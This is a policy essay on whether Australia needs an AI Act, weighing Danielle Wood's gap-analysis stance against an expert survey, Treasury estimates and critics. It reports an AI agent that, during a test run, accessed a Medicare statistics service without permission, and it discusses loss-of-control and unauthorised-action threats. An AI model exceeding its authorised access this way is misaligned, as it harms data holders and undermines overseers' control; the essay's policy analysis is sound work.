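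AI adoption varied widely with firm size, even though no firm was subject to an AI Act. In early 2025, 82% of firms with 200 to 500 employees had adopted AI, compared with 33% of firms with fewer than five. The proposed guardrails may have worried small firms more, but that can hardly explain such a wide gap.

Wood would probably agree with most of this. In the same speech she called for financial incentives for training in small and medium businesses, and for a tax system that rewards investment. She said these changes, combined with "the right approach to AI regulation", could set off a wave of AI investment. Her position requires only that regulation be an obstacle the government can avoid creating, even if it isn't the main one. That view is reasonable, but more modest than the one her audience was likely to take from the $4,300 figure.

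### Treasury's estimates

A year later, Treasury used the Commission's estimate in an analysis for Chalmers. It assumed that productivity would grow by 1.2% a year in the long term and concluded that AI would supply only some of that growth, as the political journalist Michelle Grattan reported in *Can AI fix Australia's productivity flatline?* (2026). Treasury put the current underlying rate at 0.5% to 0.8%. Adding the Commission's 0.4% a year from AI would bring it to between 0.9% and 1.2%, which matches Treasury's assumption only at the top of the range.

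Treasury also said that long-term growth could reach 1.5% to 2% if AI advances quickly abroad and spreads to Australia, but could stay at its current rate if innovation and adoption are weak and other problems persist. The difference is a percentage point or so a year, which supports Wood's view that adoption matters. The risks Grattan mentions, though, are trade barriers and geopolitical tensions. Two-thirds of Australian businesses reported using AI in some form, but fewer than one in ten described their use as significant. Treasury thought this was probably because the technology was still at an early stage.

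Later that month, the Australian Treasury's *Intergenerational Report 2026* (2026), a set of projections to 2066, opened with a chapter on the "AI revolution". Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank, thought the report's figures didn't justify the word "revolution". He pointed out in The New Daily's *Govt is hyping artificial intelligence, but its figures tell another story* (2026) that Australia already had growth of 1.2% ten years ago, before ChatGPT existed, and that even $116 billion is small in a $2.7 trillion economy that is already growing. The official estimates are far too low if AI companies are right that their systems will soon match human experts.

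By June 2026 Wood was calling the Commission's estimate conservative, and AI's progress since the estimate was made suggests she was right. A bigger gain would make each year of delayed adoption more costly, which strengthens her case against unnecessary rules. It would also mean that AI was doing far more of the work in hiring, medicine and finance, where the guardrails were meant to catch mistakes before they hurt anyone.

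## Are existing laws enough, as Wood argued?

At the Press Club, Wood said that "the risks posed by AI are mainly existing risks". AI might make it "cheaper, easier and faster for bad actors to create harms", but other laws, such as those on product safety, discrimination and fraud, already covered most of those harms. She did not say these laws were enough as they stood, and wanted officials to find and close the gaps "urgently and comprehensively". A law that needs amending is therefore no evidence against her. Her claim fails only if the gaps are very large, if governments close them too slowly, or if the most serious risks lie outside every existing law.

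An old risk can still get out of hand. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a charity's submission on Australia's cyber security strategy, gives the example of a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-made ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Extortion and hacking were already crimes, so a reviewer checking the wording of the law would find no gap. But if AI lets far more people write ransomware, the same number of police will catch a smaller share of them. In its final report, the Commission counted this as a type of legal gap. In her speech, Wood granted that AI makes crime cheaper but went straight on to say that the law covers it, as if that were enough.

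### What the reviews achieved

When Wood defended the approach to Walker in 2026, she cited the medicines regulator, the TGA, which had "already done a gap analysis and proposed some amendments". The example is a good one, but it favours her case, because the TGA's success shows that existing law can handle AI where that law is already strict. Makers of riskier medical devices must satisfy the TGA before they sell anything, whether or not the device contains AI. The TGA could therefore match all ten guardrails to rules it already had, and most of what remained was work on definitions. Discrimination law has no comparable requirement and mostly relies on someone complaining afterwards.

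Even the TGA's rules may not cover a general chatbot that people ask about their symptoms, because software counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose.

The method is harder to apply to consumer law, as Treasury's review shows. Treasury examined whether the law protects buyers of AI products as well as it protects other buyers, and found that the definition of "manufacturer" was one weak point. Suppose a firm in Adelaide takes an American company's model, adjusts it for Australian tax rules and sells it as a bookkeeping assistant. The assistant invents a deduction, and the tax office fines the customer. The fault could lie in the original model, the adjustments or what the customer typed. The customer can't tell which, and the Adelaide firm may not be able to either.

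Good Ancestors argued in its submission to Treasury, *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law*, that the firms deploying AI often have "limited ability to understand and control the risks". It wanted the law to push model developers to take safety engineering seriously. Consumer law can do some of that by making developers pay for defects, but only once the law is clear about which company is the manufacturer.

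The follow-up has been slow. In July 2026, nearly a year after Wood asked for urgency, the Attorney-General's Department published a list of the government's AI safety priorities. On consumer law, the government still planned only to "examine options" on issues such as surveillance pricing, where a shop uses personal data to decide what to charge each customer, and AI agents that shop on a person's behalf.

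Privacy law has moved further. From 10 December 2026, an organisation must state in its privacy policy if it uses a computer program to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, notes that the privacy regulator reads this requirement broadly, and that having a human review the output does not exempt an organisation. This is the kind of rule Wood wanted, because it applies to any program, so a firm can't avoid it by arguing that its software isn't AI.

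The disclosure rule would help the job applicant whose CV a biased program marked down, but only a little. She could learn from the privacy policy that the employer used such a program, if the Privacy Act covers that employer, but not why she ranked low or whether anyone had tested the program for bias. Parliament passed the change in 2024, before the Commission's inquiry began, and gave organisations two years to prepare. If that pace is normal for a modest disclosure rule, it will be hard to make further changes "urgently".

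### The AI Legislation Stress Test

Good Ancestors published a direct challenge to Wood's claim on 19 August 2025, the day after her speech and the first day of the roundtable. Its AI Legislation Stress Test was a survey of 64 experts in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law. It asked them about five threats from general-purpose AI:

- unreliable agents, which make mistakes or fabricate results while doing what the user wanted
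- unauthorised actions, where an agent competently does something the user never asked for
- misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safety features
- access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons
- loss of control, where an AI system escapes human control altogether

For each threat, the experts judged whether current government measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe that harm could be. "Moderate" meant more than nine deaths, more than 18 casualties or an economic cost above $20 million. The survey's method came from the United Kingdom's national risk assessment, according to The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), in which people who worked on the survey discuss its findings.

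A large majority of the experts judged current measures inadequate for every threat. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) reported figures of 86% for open-weight misuse and 80% for unauthorised actions by agents. The figure for loss of control was over 93%. The experts thought loss of control only 10–20% likely to cause moderate or greater harm within five years, but their median severity rating was "catastrophic", meaning more than 1,000 deaths or more than $20 billion in damage. They put the chance of such harm from dangerous capabilities at 40–50%, and The Strategist gave the expected toll as 201 to 1,000 deaths, or $2 billion to $20 billion in damage, a year. The 40–50% includes smaller incidents, such as one that killed ten people, so it is not the chance of an attack that kills hundreds.

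Good Ancestors, an advocacy group that wanted an AI Act, helps to organise the campaign Australians for AI Safety. Neither the press release nor the article explains how Good Ancestors recruited the experts, and several of those quoted in the release work on AI safety or governance for a living. People who choose that work probably worry about AI more than other experts do. A different panel might have given lower figures, though only a very different one would have brought the 93% below half.

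The wording matters more than the panel, because the experts rated government "measures", which include funding, enforcement and technical expertise as well as law. The press release reported this as a finding that "current laws" were inadequate. An expert who thought Australia badly needed a safety institute, which it did not yet have, could have answered "inadequate" and still agreed with Wood about an AI Act.

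The survey's organisers also accept, at the start of their Strategist article, that existing regulators "have most AI risks under control", which is nearly what Wood said. Both sides could agree that existing law covers most of the harms by number. They disagree when the harms are weighed by severity, because a few uncovered risks could be worse than all the covered ones combined. Wood's "mainly" doesn't address that possibility. The government has been more careful than she was. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, part of the National AI Plan, accepts that AI is likely to worsen existing national security risks and to "create new and unknown threats".

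### An agent breaks into a government website

One of the five threats, unauthorised actions, occurred within a year. Good Ancestors had illustrated it with an agent that is told to gather market research and breaks into confidential databases to get it. In the June 2026 breach, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines during a test run got into a Medicare statistics service without permission. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and file names, and that there was no sign it had accessed patients' personal details, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*.

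The reported damage was far below the survey's threshold for moderate harm. The breach therefore shows that the threat is real, but it doesn't confirm the experts' estimates of how much harm it could do.

The breach is an awkward case for Wood's claim. Hacking is an existing risk, and Australia's Criminal Code already makes it an offence to access restricted data without authority. But the offence requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. If nobody at OpenAI meant the agent to break in, it is hard to see who committed the offence. The Commission had allowed for this, since its list of legal gaps includes AI doing something that would be illegal for a person. Parliament could fill the gap without mentioning AI by making companies legally responsible for what their software does.

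Disclosure was a separate failure. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that when OpenAI finally told the Australian government in September, it sent the message to a general inbox that staff check once a day. A regulator can't enforce any law, technology-neutral or not, against an intrusion it doesn't know about.

Legal scholars have raised the wider problem that liability for AI is hard to assign and that there have been few test cases. Even a law that clearly forbids a harm may do little if the victim cannot prove who caused it. Courts normally settle such questions over time, but only if someone with evidence, money and a large enough loss brings a case. The Medicare breach may never lead to one, because the government seems to have lost very little that it could sue for.

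Other countries have the same difficulty. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) says the problems with existing protections include uncertain liability and the difficulty of working out what caused a harm. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), three leading British researchers told their government that security controls "do not define who is responsible for an agent's actions". Australia's parliamentary committee on AI, which had been asked to review whether existing laws were adequate, cited the Medicare breach when it called for better accountability. It proposed that a standing committee publish details of incidents in which agents act without authority.

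Wood's own views on jobs show the importance of having someone to hold responsible. She told Walker that radiologists would keep their jobs partly because somebody has to answer, including in court, when a scan is misread. That reasoning is sensible for a tool that a professional uses, but it helps less with an agent that takes hundreds of steps on its own.

### The objection from the Gradient Institute

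The Gradient Institute, an Australian non-profit that researches AI safety, thought the Commission had picked the wrong method. In *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025), its response to the interim report, the institute suggested replacing "AI" in the draft recommendations with another new technology, such as a new form of transport. It argued that the advice would barely change, because any sensible government would look for gaps in the law first and leave special rules until last. It concluded that the Commission had assumed, without arguing for it, that AI was a conventional technology.

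The Gradient Institute did not object to using gap analysis for older kinds of AI, such as credit scoring. It was concerned about the most advanced general-purpose systems, which differ in three ways. Their abilities may improve slowly or extremely fast, and nobody can predict which. People use them for tasks that the developers never anticipated. And the developers understand little about how the systems work inside. A gap analysis examines one use at a time, moves at the speed of a government department, and relies on officials who can judge the risk. The institute doubted that this approach would work for the most advanced systems.

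The point about unanticipated uses is weaker than it looks, because a technology-neutral law already covers tools not yet invented. Regulators are also supposed to report gaps to the new AI Safety Institute as they find them, so the reviews need not happen only once and go out of date.

Existing laws are less suited to risks that fall outside every regulator's field. The TGA can judge an AI medical device and the aviation regulator can judge an autopilot, but neither would assess whether a chatbot could help someone build a weapon. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats loss of control and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons as risks inherent in advanced general-purpose systems and not shared by narrow ones. A review that goes field by field is likely to miss them. Laws that punish people after harm occurs also do little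 good when thousands could die, since no company could pay for the damage.

The lack of expertise was a fair criticism too. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) point out in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* that the government later dropped its own plan for an advisory body of AI experts. In their view, the official safety plan was little more than "a single dot point".

The Gradient Institute's advice was closer to Wood's than its criticism suggests. It did not think the answer was necessarily "broad, mandatory regulations today". It wanted a national body to study advanced AI and measure its capabilities, so that the government would know when to act. Australia now has a similar body, the AI Safety Institute. By July 2026 it had begun testing frontier systems and had finished a project with the Gradient Institute on the risks of many AI agents interacting. The Commission's interim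 report had not proposed such a body, so this doesn't vindicate the Commission. Still, someone can reject Wood's reasoning about advanced AI and agree with her about what to do first.

### Wood's reply

Wood gave her fullest answer in the interview with Walker, around the time of the Medicare breach and months before the public heard of it. Walker asked for the most plausible reason her approach might turn out wrong, and she said it would be if AI posed "a lot of risks that sat outside existing legal frameworks". She also told him that everything she had said about gap analysis assumed AI was a "normal technology", meaning one that spreads gradually and that institutions can keep under control.

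Wood thought AI might be both normal and abnormal, and that people should pay attention to existential risk because quite a few credible experts take it seriously. She had concluded from a recent speech by Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister and economist, that any significant chance of catastrophe justifies sensible steps to prevent it. But she did not think an Australian AI Act was one of those steps. She expected that if a system got out of control, it would happen overseas, and "we will get taken out in the crossfire". She thought the Act would burden Australian businesses without making anyone safer. She put her hopes in the AI Safety Institute, which works with similar bodies abroad, and in a more formal international agreement.

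Wood's argument is hard to rebut on existential risk, because an Australian law cannot stop an American or Chinese company from training a dangerous system in its own country. Walker asked whether Australia could obtain safety commitments in return for hosting computing power, as it has done in return for supplying uranium. Wood doubted that Australia would ever have a big enough share of the world's computing power, and she is probably right.

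Her reply leaves out most of the risks between biased hiring software and human extinction. An agent that empties a customer's bank account or breaks into a hospital's records isn't an existential threat, and the company responsible may well be selling it in Australia. In that case the government has leverage, because the company wants Australian customers. It already uses that leverage to set design rules for imported cars, the Commission's own example. Greg Sadler, who led the Stress Test, also drew a comparison with cars in the Australians for AI Safety release. He said that making local businesses responsible for risks inside a developer's model was like telling drivers to fit their own airbags.

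Cars are easier to control than software because customs officers can hold a car at the port, while a determined user can still reach a blocked website. A developer that dislikes the rules can also withdraw from Australia, though that is less likely if the country asks for the same tests as larger markets.

A duty on sales would work better against some threats than others. It would help most with unreliable or unauthorised agents, because Australian firms buy them and the developer can test them first. It would do less about dangerous capabilities, since a hacker in another country could use a model there to attack an Australian hospital. It would do very little about open-weight models, which people can download from abroad for free, or about loss of control in a foreign laboratory. Of the surveyed experts, 86% called current measures inadequate for open-weight models and 93% called them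 inadequate for loss of control. The survey's organisers wanted an AI Act, but these figures are not evidence that an Australian one would work against either threat.

A duty that covered only products on sale would also have missed the Medicare agent, which was a prototype. The government has since chosen a broader basis for its rules. On 10 November 2026, The Straits Times reported, Albanese said that AI companies operating in Australia would have to report security breaches and submit their frontier models to independent evaluation, under a new safety regulator. OpenAI sells its products in Australia and is helping to build a large data centre near Sydney, so it has something to lose by refusing. It has said it would support compulsory reporting. OpenAI is only one company, and reporting is one of the easier duties, but the government has more leverage here than Wood allowed for in her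 answer.

Parliament could write the reporting duty in neutral terms that cover any automated intrusion. A rule about evaluating frontier AI models seems much harder to write that way, so it would be a reasonable candidate for an AI-specific law under the Commission's last-resort test.

The institutions Wood preferred may also need such a law. Britain's safety institute is older than Australia's, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of legal powers to get access to models among ten gaps in British safeguards. Without those powers, an institute can test only what companies agree to show it. Wood compared an international agreement on AI to one on climate change, where every country is tempted to let the others do the work. Governments keep their climate promises largely by passing laws at home, and an agreement on AI would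 probably require Australia to do the same.
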